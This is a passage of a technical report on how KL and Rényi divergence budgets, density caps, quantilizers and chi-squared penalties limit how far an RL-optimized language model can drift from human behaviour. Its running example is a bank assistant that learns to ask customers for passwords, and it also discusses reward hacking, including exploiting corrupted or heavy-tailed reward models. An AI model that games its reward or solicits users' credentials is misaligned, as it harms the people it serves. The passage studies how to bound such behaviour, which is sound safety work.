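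To study chaining, one would instead record a policy's answers under a known KL budget and compare them with the imitator's probabilities and the human counts. This would estimate all three gaps on the same questions, except for answers so rare that no one in the human sample chose them.

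## A KL budget on an imitator accurate in Rényi divergence

An imitation error and a KL budget don't chain because neither limits E_π[ln(β/τ)], the imitator's overestimate of human log-probabilities averaged over the optimized policy's replies. A stronger guarantee about the imitator, a limit on the Rényi divergence D_α(β‖τ) for some order α above 1, makes large overestimates rare enough to combine with the KL budget, although the resulting bound has larger constants or higher orders than a true triangle inequality.

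### The weak triangle inequality

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proves the general result from Hölder's inequality. For nonnegative functions f and g, and numbers p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1, Hölder's inequality is

Σ f · g ≤ (Σ f^p)^(1/p) · (Σ g^q)^(1/q).

With p = q = 2 it is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The proof has four steps.

1. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, exp((α − 1) · D_α(π‖τ)) = Σ π^α · τ^(1−α).
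2. Multiply and divide each term by β^(α−1/p). The term becomes f · g, with f = π^α / β^(α−1/p) and g = β^(α−1/p) / τ^(α−1).
3. Apply Hölder's inequality. The sum of f^p involves only π and β, and its power 1/p equals exp((α − 1/p) · D_pα(π‖β)). The sum of g^q involves only β and τ, and its power 1/q equals exp((α − 1) · D_r(β‖τ)), where r = q(α − 1/p).
4. Take logarithms and divide by α − 1:

D_α(π‖τ) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_pα(π‖β) + D_r(β‖τ).

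This is the weak triangle inequality. *Faster high-accuracy log-concave sampling via algorithmic warm starts* (2023) explains that it is called weak because the orders on the right are higher than α and a factor above 1 multiplies one of the terms. A larger p requires a higher order for the policy's step and a lower one for the imitator's.

Mironov lists several special cases, including these three:

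| Choice | Bound on D_α(π‖τ) | The same bound at α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p = q = 2 | (α − ½)/(α − 1) · D_2α(π‖β) + D_(2α−1)(β‖τ) | 1.5 · D₄(π‖β) + D₃(β‖τ) |
| p → ∞ | α/(α − 1) · D_∞(π‖β) + D_α(β‖τ) | 2 · D_∞(π‖β) + D₂(β‖τ) |
| q → ∞ | D_α(π‖β) + D_∞(β‖τ) | D₂(π‖β) + D_∞(β‖τ) |

Suppose the bank's staff ask for a password in 1 reply per 1,000, the imitator in 2 and the optimized policy in 10. Then D₂(π‖τ) is 0.078. The three bounds, from top to bottom, are 0.40, 3.22 and 0.72. The first, with p = q = 2, is the tightest here, but it is still about five times the actual divergence.

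A developer whose guarantees for both steps have the same order can choose p so that the two terms of the bound also share that order, which is α + √(α² − α), or about 2α − 0.5. At α = 2, this gives D₂(π‖τ) ≤ 1.41 · D₃.₄₁(π‖β) + D₃.₄₁(β‖τ).

The max-divergence obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. For every reply, ln(π/τ) = ln(π/β) + ln(β/τ), and the largest value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the largest values. So if the policy assigns no reply more than 10 times its probability under the imitator, and the imitator assigns no reply more than 3 times its human probability, then the policy assigns no reply more than 30 times its human probability.

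Higher orders are valuable because they protect better against rare events. Mironov uses the inequality

π(A) ≤ ( exp(D_α(π‖τ)) · τ(A) )^((α−1)/α).

Suppose staff ask for a password once in a million replies. If D₂(π‖τ) is at most 1 nat, the policy asks in at most 0.16% of its replies. If D₁₀(π‖τ) is at most 1 nat, the limit is about 0.001%. If we know only that KL(π‖τ) is at most 1 nat, the policy could ask in up to 9.5% of its replies.

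But a KL budget doesn't limit the first term of any of these bounds. In the earlier coin example, where reinforcement learning raised the probability of A from one in a million to 0.0016, KL(π‖β) was 0.01 nats but D₄(π‖β) was 5.2 nats.

### The version for an ordinary KL budget

For a developer who limits only KL(π‖β), the useful inequality is

KL(π‖τ) ≤ (1 + 1/s) · KL(π‖β) + D_(1+s)(β‖τ), for any s > 0.

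It follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which implies that for any function g of the reply,

E_π[g] ≤ KL(π‖β) + ln E_β[e^g].

To prove this, let γ be the imitator reweighted by e^g, so that γ(x) = β(x) · e^(g(x)) / E_β[e^g]. Then KL(π‖γ) = KL(π‖β) − E_π[g] + ln E_β[e^g]. Since a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the formula.

Now let g be s · ln(β/τ), a multiple of the imitator's log-ratio.

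1. E_β[e^g] is Σ β^(1+s) · τ^(−s), and its logarithm is s · D_(1+s)(β‖τ).
2. The formula therefore gives s · E_π[ln(β/τ)] ≤ KL(π‖β) + s · D_(1+s)(β‖τ).
3. Divide by s and add KL(π‖β) to both sides. The left side becomes KL(π‖β) + E_π[ln(β/τ)], which equals KL(π‖τ).

Some statements of the formula, such as the one in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024), cover only bounded functions, but ln(β/τ) may be unbounded. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) states it for every g with a finite E_β[e^g], which here means that D_(1+s)(β‖τ) is finite. If D_(1+s)(β‖τ) is infinite, the inequality holds trivially because the bound is infinite.

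At s = 1, the inequality becomes

KL(π‖τ) ≤ 2 · KL(π‖β) + ln(1 + χ²(β‖τ)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* (2026) proves this case with the log-ratio argument above. Altschuler and Chewi (2024), in *Shifted Composition III*, get it from the weak triangle inequality instead, by letting α and p approach 1 together.

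As s grows, the coefficient falls towards 1 and the Rényi divergence rises towards D_∞(β‖τ), which gives the inequality whose quantum form Sutter and Renner proved. As s shrinks, the Rényi divergence approaches KL(β‖τ), but the coefficient goes to infinity. This is consistent with the coin example, where KL(π‖τ) could be arbitrarily large even when KL(π‖β) and KL(β‖τ) were small.

For example, suppose staff ask for a password in one reply per 10,000 and the imitator in one per 1,000. With all other replies lumped together, the bounds for three KL budgets are:

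| s | 1 + 1/s | D_(1+s)(β‖τ) | Bound at b = 0.01 | Bound at b = 1 | Bound at b = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0081 | 0.028 | 2.01 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 1.55 | 7.55 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 1.56 | 6.90 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.71 | 7.11 |
| ∞ | 1 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Largest possible KL(π‖τ) | | | 0.028 | 1.51 | 6.83 |

The best s is small when the budget is small, because the coefficient then adds little to the bound, and larger when the budget is large. In all three columns, the bound at the best s is close to the largest divergence that a policy can reach. If s can take any positive value, the best bound equals that divergence.

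A lemma in *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* implies that, for given β, τ and s, no constant smaller than D_(1+s)(β‖τ) makes the inequality hold for every policy. Equality holds for the policy proportional to β · (β/τ)^s, which is the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 1/s when the reward is ln(β/τ), the imitator's own error. Real rewards differ from this one, so the bound is pessimistic unless replies whose probability the imitator overestimates also tend to score well.

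A Rényi limit helps because it controls the tail of ln(β/τ). By Markov's inequality, the probability under β that ln(β/τ) exceeds t is at most exp(−s · (t − D_(1+s)(β‖τ))). This is the light-tailed case of the theorems by Kwa and colleagues, in which a KL budget limits the average. In the coin example with a total of 15.7 nats, KL(β‖τ) is only 0.01 nats but D₂(β‖τ) is 9,987 nats, so a developer who could see D₂ would know that something was wrong.

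A valid bound can still be weak. In the table, a budget of 1 nat allows the assistant to ask for a password in 22% of its replies, although the staff do so in only 0.01% of theirs. With a 10-nat budget and s = 1, the bound on KL(π‖τ) is at least 20 nats. A policy within 20 nats of humans could still write, in about 9% of its replies, something that humans write with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The s = 1 inequality has another drawback, which is that it leaves D₂(β‖τ) on the right even when π and β are identical. Chewi and Wibisono (2026), in *Complexity of Non-Log-Concave Sampling in Fisher Information*, prove an alternative that reduces to KL(β‖τ) in that case:

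KL(π‖τ) ≤ KL(π‖β) + KL(β‖τ) + (2 + D₂(β‖τ)) · √χ²(π‖β).

The argument starts from the same decomposition as *Multilevel Stein variational gradient descent with applications to Bayesian inverse problems*, in which the correction term is (E_π − E_β)[ln(β/τ)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this term is at most the root-mean-square of ln(β/τ) under β times the square root of χ²(π‖β). A bound on D₂(β‖τ) bounds the root-mean-square, again by controlling the tail of ln(β/τ).

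This inequality requires a small chi-squared divergence in the policy's step, which a KL budget doesn't guarantee. It can also be much looser. For the policy that reaches the table's maximum at b = 0.01, it gives 0.47 nats instead of 0.028. The inequality suits Chewi and Wibisono because they can make their approximation step as accurate as they like, whereas reinforcement learning is supposed to move the policy.

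### The same problem in privacy and sampling

Researchers in two other fields routinely chain divergences this way. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what an algorithm publishes about a database. The algorithm adds random noise, so each database gives a distribution over outputs. In Mironov's version, D_α between the output distributions must be at most ε for any two databases that differ in one person's record. Pure differential privacy, the original and stricter definition, puts the same limit on the max-divergence.

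Three distributions appear when a couple wants to know how much their two records matter together. Start with the database that includes both, remove one record, then remove the other. The definition limits the divergence for each removal, and the couple needs a limit on the divergence from start to finish. Mironov applies the case p = q = 2 and gets

D_(α/2)(both‖neither) ≤ (α − 1)/(α − 2) · D_α(both‖one) + D_(α−1)(one‖neither) ≤ 3ε,

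provided α is at least 4. (The coefficients then add up to at most 2.5, so 3 is a round number.) Under pure differential privacy, the limit for the couple is 2ε, because max-divergences add.

We can check how much the weak inequality loses when the noise is Gaussian. Mironov shows that moving the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² by μ gives D_α = α · μ²/(2σ²). If each removal moves the mean by 1 in the same direction, the true divergence for the couple at order α/2 is 2ε, so the bound of 3ε is reasonably good. The loss compounds for larger groups. For a family of four, Mironov's result gives 9ε at order α/4, while pure differential privacy gives 4ε.

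Sampling algorithms pose a problem even closer to the bank's. They aim to draw random points from a target distribution, such as the distribution of a statistical model's parameters given some data. The Langevin diffusion is a random motion that drifts towards more probable points, and under suitable conditions its distribution converges to the target. A computer can't follow this motion continuously, so it takes small discrete steps. The distribution of the computer's output corresponds to π, the distribution of the exact diffusion after the same running time to β, and the target to τ.

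Altschuler and Chewi chain the two gaps with the s = 1 inequality:

KL(computer‖target) ≤ 2 · KL(computer‖diffusion) + ln(1 + χ²(diffusion‖target)).

The discretization error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the diffusion's term shrinks exponentially with running time. Altschuler and Chewi therefore choose a running time long enough to make the diffusion's term small, then a step size small enough to control the discretization error. Reaching a total divergence of ε² in d dimensions takes about d/ε² steps, ignoring logarithms and the shape of the target.

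Chewi and Wibisono apply the weak triangle inequality with p = 1.5, which gives D₂(π‖τ) ≤ (4/3) · D₃(π‖β) + D₄(β‖τ). The order 3 fits the accuracy guarantee they assume for one component of their algorithm.

These fields can use the inequalities because researchers control or know the distributions. A privacy engineer picks the noise, can calculate its divergences in both directions, and can ensure that any output possible for one database is possible for its neighbours. In sampling, the target's formula is known up to a constant factor. Altschuler and Chewi also assume a starting distribution with a finite chi-squared divergence from the target, which the diffusion then reduces. The bank has no formula for its staff's behaviour and no known process for reducing D₂(β‖τ).

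### Why human text makes the divergence infinite

Log-loss training limits KL(τ‖β), but every inequality in this section uses a divergence from β to τ. A small imitation error does not limit D_(1+s)(β‖τ). For example, if the imitator sometimes asks for a password and staff never do, both D_(1+s)(β‖τ) and KL(β‖τ) are infinite.

A language model gives every possible text a positive probability. To choose the next token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum. Exponentials are positive, so every token gets some probability, and so does every text. *Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) proves that a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under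 the second. With the imitator first and humans second, a single text that humans would never write therefore makes the divergence infinite.

An imitator that follows Laplace's rule gives every reply positive probability, including replies to which τ gives probability zero. D_(1+s)(β‖τ) therefore stays infinite however much data the imitator has and however small the imitation error becomes.

In the table above, staff ask for a password once in 10,000 replies, and the bound at a budget of 0.01 is 0.028 nats. If the bank retrains its staff so that they never ask, the bound becomes infinite, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The inequality is therefore least informative about events that humans never cause, which are usually the ones a developer most wants to prevent.

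Even if humans give every reply some positive probability, since a tired employee could type anything, the divergence can be very large. If the imitator gives a kind of reply probability 10⁻⁶ and humans give it 10⁻³⁰, D₂(β‖τ) is about 41 nats. Lower orders penalize this mismatch less. At s = 0.1, D₁.₁(β‖τ) is only 0.0025 nats, but the coefficient on the KL budget rises from 2 to 11. A budget of 0.01 nats would then give a good total bound of about 0.11 nats, while a budget of 10 nats would give about 110.

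### What could supply the missing bound

The most direct remedy is access to the demonstrator's probabilities. If the demonstrator is another model, a developer can sample replies from the imitator and average β(x)/τ(x), whose mean is exp(D₂(β‖τ)). This average is unreliable because rare replies can dominate it. Suppose one reply in a million has a ratio of a billion. Then D₂(β‖τ) is 6.9 nats, but 10,000 samples have a 99% chance of missing every such reply, and the estimate of D₂ would then be close to zero. A trustworthy upper bound on D₂ would need a mathematical argument about the two models, such as a proven cap on the ratio.

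With that access, however, the developer doesn't need the chained bound after training. It can estimate KL(π‖τ) directly from samples of π, and could even use it as the penalty. The chained bound would still be useful before training, as a guarantee that covers every policy within the budget.

For human demonstrators, counting replies by category works if the categories are few and common. Suppose staff replies are 60% solutions, 30% partial solutions, 9% referrals and 1% requests to phone the bank, and the imitator's proportions are 55%, 32%, 10% and 3%. Then D₂(β‖τ) over the four categories is 0.046 nats. Merging replies into categories can't increase KL(π‖β), so with a budget of 0.1 nats, KL(π‖τ) over the categories is at most 0.25. This bounds the policy's divergence from humans using measurable quantities. It assumes that the sample of human replies is representative and large enough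 to estimate the smallest category well. It doesn't cover changes within a category, such as referrals that now ask for a password.

Counting doesn't work for things people never do. The inequality has τ in the denominator, so it needs a positive lower bound on the human rate, and replies without the event can't provide one, however many are counted.

The developer could instead truncate the imitator by setting some of its probabilities to zero. For example, they could delete every next token with a probability below 0.1%, rescale the remaining probabilities, and use the truncated model as the reference for the KL budget. Any finite budget then rules out every reply that contains a deleted token.

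The divergence is finite only if humans give positive probability to every reply that remains after truncation. A threshold on tokens doesn't ensure this, because a harmful sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. For example, every token of "Please send me your password" might pass. The developer could also filter out password requests, and a KL budget would then keep them out of the policy without any chaining. But a filter removes only replies that the developer anticipated and the filter detects, and if even one kind of reply that humans never write remains, D_(1+s)(β‖τ) is still infinite.

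Truncation also removes tokens that people do write. If the deleted tokens make up 1% of human probability at each position, only 37% of human replies of 100 tokens avoid them all. The other 63% become impossible for the optimized policy, and KL(τ‖β) becomes infinite. The chained bound still holds, because it uses only the divergence from β to τ. For an otherwise perfect imitator, rescaling multiplies the probability of a 100-token reply that avoids the deleted tokens by 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or 2.7, so D_∞(β‖τ) is 1 nat. A real imitator adds its own overestimates at each token, and those factors multiply over a long reply.

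Finally, the developer could state the guarantee relative to a mixture τ′ of 99% human replies and 1% imitator replies instead. No reply is more than 100 times as likely under the imitator as under τ′, so D_∞(β‖τ′) is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and KL(π‖τ′) ≤ b + 4.6. This requires no assumption about the staff, but it treats some of the imitator's replies as human. If the imitator asks for a password in 1% of its replies, one in 10,000 replies from the mixture will ask for one, even though the staff never do.

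## Capping probability ratios on an imitator trained by log-loss

The Rényi bounds are infinite if the imitator can write anything that humans never would. A developer can still keep password requests rare without a finite divergence from β to τ, as long as β(A) is small and π(A) can't be many times larger than β(A). Ordinary log-loss training makes β(A) small, and a density cap limits how many times larger π(A) can be.

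### From log loss to the probability of one event

Suppose staff never ask for a password. Merging all replies into "asks" and "doesn't ask" can't increase the KL divergence, so

−ln(1 − β(A)) ≤ KL(τ‖β) = ε, and therefore β(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε.

KL(τ‖β) is good enough here because any probability the imitator gives to password requests is taken from the replies that staff do write. An imitation error of 0.0001 nats therefore allows at most one password request per 10,000 replies. Pinsker's inequality gives a weaker bound of 71 per 10,000.

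The squared Hellinger distance gives a similar bound if staff sometimes ask. It is the sum of (√τ(x) − √β(x))² over all replies x, which equals 2 − 2·BC(τ,β), where BC is the Bhattacharyya coefficient from the section on total variation.

1. That section showed that BC(τ,β) ≥ e^(−ε/2), which is at least 1 − ε/2. The squared Hellinger distance is therefore at most ε.
2. The same holds after merging replies into two outcomes, so (√β(A) − √τ(A))² ≤ ε.
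3. Hence √β(A) ≤ √τ(A) + √ε. Squaring gives β(A) ≤ τ(A) + ε + 2√(τ(A)·ε), and the last term is at most τ(A) + ε.

So, for every event A,

β(A) ≤ 2τ(A) + 2ε.

If staff ask for a password in 0.1% of their replies and ε is 0.0001, the imitator asks in at most 0.22% of its replies, or 0.17% without the rounding in step 3.

The Hellinger distance is also useful when ε is infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a coin that rarely lands heads. If the training data contain no heads, the best-fitting model gives heads probability zero, and ε is infinite although the model is nearly right. If the true rate of heads is 0.001, the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.001, and the event bound holds with that number in place of ε. The paper also guarantees that, for the model with the lowest training log loss, the squared Hellinger distance from the data distribution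 shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Its guarantee for KL has an extra factor that depends on the largest probability ratio between the data distribution and the model. Both guarantees assume that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly, and both weaken as the class gets richer, so they may not be informative for a large network.

### Policies that satisfy a cap

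A density cap of c means that π(x) ≤ c · β(x) for every reply x. Summing over the replies in A gives π(A) ≤ c · β(A), and so

π(A) ≤ c · (2τ(A) + 2ε).

If staff never ask for a password, the probability that the assistant asks for one in a reply is at most c · (1 − e^(−ε)). With c = 100 and ε = 0.000001, that is at most 1 in 10,000. No better bound is possible from c and ε alone, because an imitator that copies the staff exactly, except that it asks for a password with probability 1 − e^(−ε), has an imitation error of exactly ε, and a capped policy can multiply that probability by c. Both c and ε apply to whole replies and tend to grow with reply length.

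A cap also limits expected harm. If a stolen password costs the bank $1 million and nothing else costs it anything, the same c and ε limit the expected cost to $100 per reply.

The capped policy with the highest average reward gives the best-scoring replies c times their probability under the imitator, starting from the top, until its probabilities sum to 1. This means it picks at random from the top 1/c of the imitator's replies. Jessica Taylor named such agents quantilizers in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The concern was that a utility function may leave out things people care about. The abstract's example is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

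*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some states. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold, and stays there. If 100 states pass the threshold and one is corrupt, the agent ends up in the corrupt state 1% of the time. A maximizer would always end up there if the corrupt state had the highest observed reward. The paper proves that the agent's average loss of true reward approaches zero as the fraction of corrupt states does.

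Best-of-n sampling is a more common capped policy. The developer draws n replies from the imitator and sends the one with the highest reward. A reply x can be sent only if it appears among the n draws, so the probability of sending it is at most n times β(x). Best-of-100 therefore satisfies a cap of 100, whatever the reward is. Chen and colleagues use the same argument in one of their proofs.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the imitator is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives this formula and one for the Rényi divergence of every order. For n = 100, the Rényi formula gives 3.9 nats at order 2 and approaches ln n = 4.6 nats at high orders. The KL formula can overstate the true value. In numerical examples from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment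 policy* (2024), the exact KL levels off as n grows, while the formula keeps rising.

Developers also often train the model to imitate only the sampled replies that succeeded. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls this success conditioning. For text, the training target is β conditioned on success, so the ratio of a reply's probability under the target to its probability under β is at most 1 divided by the success rate. If the imitator solves 20% of problems, the target makes no reply more than five times as likely.

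Policies from ordinary reinforcement learning don't automatically satisfy a cap, but the developer can impose one when the model runs. The developer can compute both π(x) and β(x) for any sampled reply x. If π(x) is at most c · β(x), the software keeps the reply. If π(x) is larger, the software keeps the reply with probability c · β(x)/π(x) and replaces it with a fresh sample from the imitator if it is rejected. The resulting policy satisfies a cap of c + 1, because kept replies contribute at most c · β(x) to the probability of x and replacements contribute at most β(x).

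### The same budget in three measures

Suppose the imitator asks for a password once in a million replies, and the developer allows a divergence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. How often the policy can ask for a password depends on which divergence the developer limits.

- **KL.** Let p be π(A). The largest p allowed solves p · ln(p/10⁻⁶) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)) = 4.605. The solution is p = 0.381, where the two terms are 4.902 and −0.297. The assistant can ask in 38% of its replies.
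- **Rényi divergence of order 2.** This equals ln(1 + χ²), so χ² can be at most 99. For two outcomes χ² is (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), where q = β(A). Solving gives p ≈ q + √(99q) = 0.00995, or 1%.
- **Max-divergence.** A limit of ln 100 is a density cap of 100, so p is at most 100 · 10⁻⁶, or 0.01%.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β(A). If staff never ask for a password, β(A) is at most about ε, so the first column can also be read as the imitation error.

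| β(A) | KL ≤ 4.6 nats | Order 2 ≤ 4.6 nats | Cap of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 57% | 10% | 1% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 38% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 25% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |

When β(A) is 1%, 4.6 nats is enough for the policy to always ask for the password under all three constraints, so a cap doesn't make a poor imitator safe. The cap's advantage is that its bound on password requests falls in proportion to the imitation error. To keep password requests below 1%, the imitation error must be below about 10⁻⁴ with the cap, 10⁻⁶ with the order-2 limit, and 10⁻²⁰² with the KL budget.

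Russo proves a general result about actions to which the starting policy gives a small probability δ. For a fixed budget, the largest probability a new policy can give such an action scales as √δ under a chi-squared limit and as 1/ln(1/δ) under a KL limit.

### Chaining with an added term

The bound from log loss has both a multiplier and an added term, and bounds of this form chain by substitution. If, for every event A,

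π(A) ≤ c · β(A) + d and β(A) ≤ c′ · τ(A) + d′,

then

π(A) ≤ c·c′ · τ(A) + d + c·d′.

Total variation distance fits the same form, with a multiplier of 1 and the distance as the added term. Chaining the bounds multiplies the imitator's added term by the policy's multiplier but leaves the policy's added term unchanged, so a developer who plans to optimize hard needs a better imitator.

The formula extends to any number of steps, which matters for success conditioning. The developer trains a new model on the successful replies by log loss, so the new model matches the capped target only approximately, with error ε₂. If the success rate is 20%, the three steps have multipliers of 2, 5 and 2, and the new model gives A a probability of at most 20 · τ(A) + 20ε + 2ε₂. The developer can estimate ε₂, unlike ε, because the target gives each successful reply x a probability of β(x) divided by the success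 rate, and the developer can compute both.

Chen and colleagues study a closely related quantity, the coverage profile. Cov_N(P‖Q) is the probability, for an outcome drawn from P, that P(x)/Q(x) is at least N. Any policy satisfies

π(A) ≤ c · β(A) + Cov_c(π‖β),

since the replies in A with a ratio below c contribute at most c · β(A), and the rest contribute at most Cov_c(π‖β). A KL budget of b keeps this added term below b/(ln c − 1 + 1/c), by another of their results. So a KL budget does chain with log loss, but very expensively. With a budget of 4.6 nats, bringing the added term down to 1% requires a multiplier of about 10²⁰⁰.

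They also prove that coverage is transitive. With the report's three distributions, their chain rule is

Cov_(c·c′)(π‖τ) ≤ Cov_c(π‖β) + c · Cov_(c′)(β‖τ).

The proof splits the policy's replies in the same way. Replies where π(x)/β(x) exceeds c account for the first term. For the rest, β(x)/τ(x) must exceed c′, and their probability under π is at most c times their probability under β.

However, Chen and colleagues use the profile in the opposite direction. They measure Cov_N(τ‖β), the share of the training data that the model makes at least N times too rare. This shows what the model leaves out, which determines whether best-of-n can find good replies. Safety relative to humans depends on Cov_N(β‖τ), which shows what the imitator adds. Their conversion from KL to coverage needs the two distributions in the same order, so ε can't bound Cov_N(β‖τ) that way. Their conversion from Hellinger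 distance can, because the Hellinger distance is symmetric. It gives

Cov_N(β‖τ) ≤ ε · N/(√N − 1)².

For N = 100, the right side is 1.23ε, so at most a fraction 1.23ε of the imitator's replies are ones it writes at least 100 times as often as humans do. This includes all of its replies that humans never write.

### Why a penalty can work where a budget fails

The best policy under a KL penalty satisfies a density cap if the reward is bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The closed form from the first section is

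π(x) = β(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under β. Since no reward is negative, Z is at least 1. Since no reward exceeds 1, the exponential is at most e^(1/λ). Hence π(x) ≤ e^(1/λ) · β(x) for every reply.

With λ = 0.2, the cap is e⁵, or about 148. If staff never ask for a password, an imitation error below 0.000067 nats keeps the assistant's probability of asking for one below 1%. With λ = 0.05, the cap is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the same guarantee needs an imitation error below 2 × 10⁻¹¹ nats. The penalty lets the bounds be chained in both cases, but only the first result is of much practical use.

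The best policy under a KL budget has the same exponential form, but a budget doesn't give a cap because it doesn't fix λ. Suppose only password requests earn reward. When β(A) is one in 1,000, a budget of 4.6 nats gives the same policy as a penalty with λ = 0.125. At one in a million the equivalent λ is 0.075, and at one in a billion it is 0.051. As the request becomes rarer under the imitator, the budget lets the policy multiply its probability by a larger factor. Under a fixed penalty, the reward from a sufficiently rare exploit doesn't offset the KL penalty for making it likely, so its probability stays low.

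The cap depends on the range of the total reward, not the reward per step. If an episode of Cohen and colleagues' teaching experiment allows 25 student replies, the total can reach 25, and the cap at λ = 0.2 is e¹²⁵, or about 10⁵⁴. This fits the trouble they had with a constant penalty. Resetting the reference multiplies the caps, so with λ = 0.417 the cap is 11 for one round and 1,331 for three.

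Training also has to reach the optimum. For any policy π, the shortfall in the penalized objective equals λ · KL(π‖π*), where π* is the optimal policy. If λ = 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.001, which would look negligible on a reward curve, then KL(π‖π*) is 0.005 nats. If the optimal policy asks for a password in 0.015% of its replies, π could then ask in 0.26%, about 17 times as often.

### Adding a chi-squared penalty

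The cap from a KL penalty grows exponentially in 1/λ, so a modest error in choosing λ can remove the protection. Adding a chi-squared penalty makes the growth linear. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the sum of KL(π‖β) and half the chi-squared divergence. At the optimum, the ratio z = π(x)/β(x) satisfies z + ln z = r(x)/λ + C, where C is the same for every reply.

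Some reply must have a probability ratio z of at most 1, so its z + ln z is at most 1. Rewards differ by at most 1, so z + ln z is at most 1 + 1/λ for every reply. When z is above 1, ln z is positive, so z ≤ 1 + 1/λ. This caps the ratio at 6 for λ = 0.2 and 21 for λ = 0.05.

The order of the arguments in a KL penalty also matters. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a general family of penalties that includes KL in both orders and KL plus chi-squared. The table compares these penalties for the bank, using the paper's formula for the optimal policy. It assumes that the imitator asks for a password once in a million replies and that only those requests earn reward.

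| Penalty, times λ | Requests at λ = 0.2 | Requests at λ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL(π‖β) | 0.015% | 99.8% |
| KL(π‖β) plus half of chi-squared | 0.00045% | 0.0018% |
| KL(β‖π) | 80% | 95% |

KL(β‖π), the order used in the Hanabi and driving experiments, does not cap the ratio π(A)/β(A). When an event A is very rare under β, the optimal policy still gives it a probability of about 1 − λ, so the ratio grows without limit as β(A) shrinks.

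The penalties differ in strength at the same λ, so the second row partly reflects a stronger penalty. But the linear growth is an advantage at any strength, since halving λ roughly doubles the cap with chi-squared and squares it with KL alone.

Huang and colleagues turn the combined penalty into a training method called χPO, which modifies direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies that people have compared, without a separate reward model, and uses ln z, where z = π/β. χPO replaces ln z with z + ln z, a one-line change apart from some clipping. Huang and colleagues prove that, with n comparisons, the model's true average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times √(C/n), where C is 1 plus that policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference. DPO's known guarantees depend on the largest such divergence among all the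 policies it might learn.

Chi-squared suits this purpose because it limits how much the reward model's error can grow as the policy moves away from β. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error under π is at most √C times its root-mean-square error under β. The same argument limited π(A) to about √(100 · β(A)) in the equal-budget comparison, where it was applied to the probability of an event instead of the size of an error. The guarantee covers true reward, not resemblance to humans, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

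Stronger penalties need not slow learning much. Wu and colleagues study a developer who keeps collecting human comparisons during training. For every penalty that meets their conditions, the total shortfall in the penalized objective grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The choice of penalty affects this result through a constant, which by their definition is 1 for KL(π‖β) and less than 1 when chi-squared is added. Chi-squared alone and total variation do not meet their conditions.

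### Rewards without an upper limit

A KL penalty gives no cap if the reward is unbounded. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the reward is also heavy-tailed under β, a policy can reach arbitrarily high rewards within a fixed KL limit. They note that a bounded reward avoids this problem. Another option is to limit a higher-order divergence, such as chi-squared. If the reward has finite variance under the imitator, then by Cauchy–Schwarz again, limiting chi-squared to 99 lets the average reward rise by at most √99, or about 10, standard deviations.

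*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves a finite limit of this kind for every Rényi order α above 1 and a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The best policy under such a budget gives zero probability to replies whose reward r is below some threshold t. Above the threshold, the ratio π/β grows as (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)), which is linear at α = 2. As α goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero, so every reply above the threshold gets the same ratio and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

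Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the paper's experiments use either a training reward deliberately made heavy-tailed or unusual token sequences chosen to attack a reward model. In both settings, penalties of higher Rényi order reduced the inflation of the training reward and kept it closer to a trusted reward than KL did. There is still no guarantee here for the KL penalty itself. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves that learning with a KL penalty can tolerate a reward model that is slightly wrong everywhere, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

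### What a cap costs in reward

Every policy that satisfies a cap of 100 also satisfies a KL budget of 4.6 nats, so the highest reward achievable under the cap is at most the highest achievable under the budget. The difference depends on where the reward comes from.

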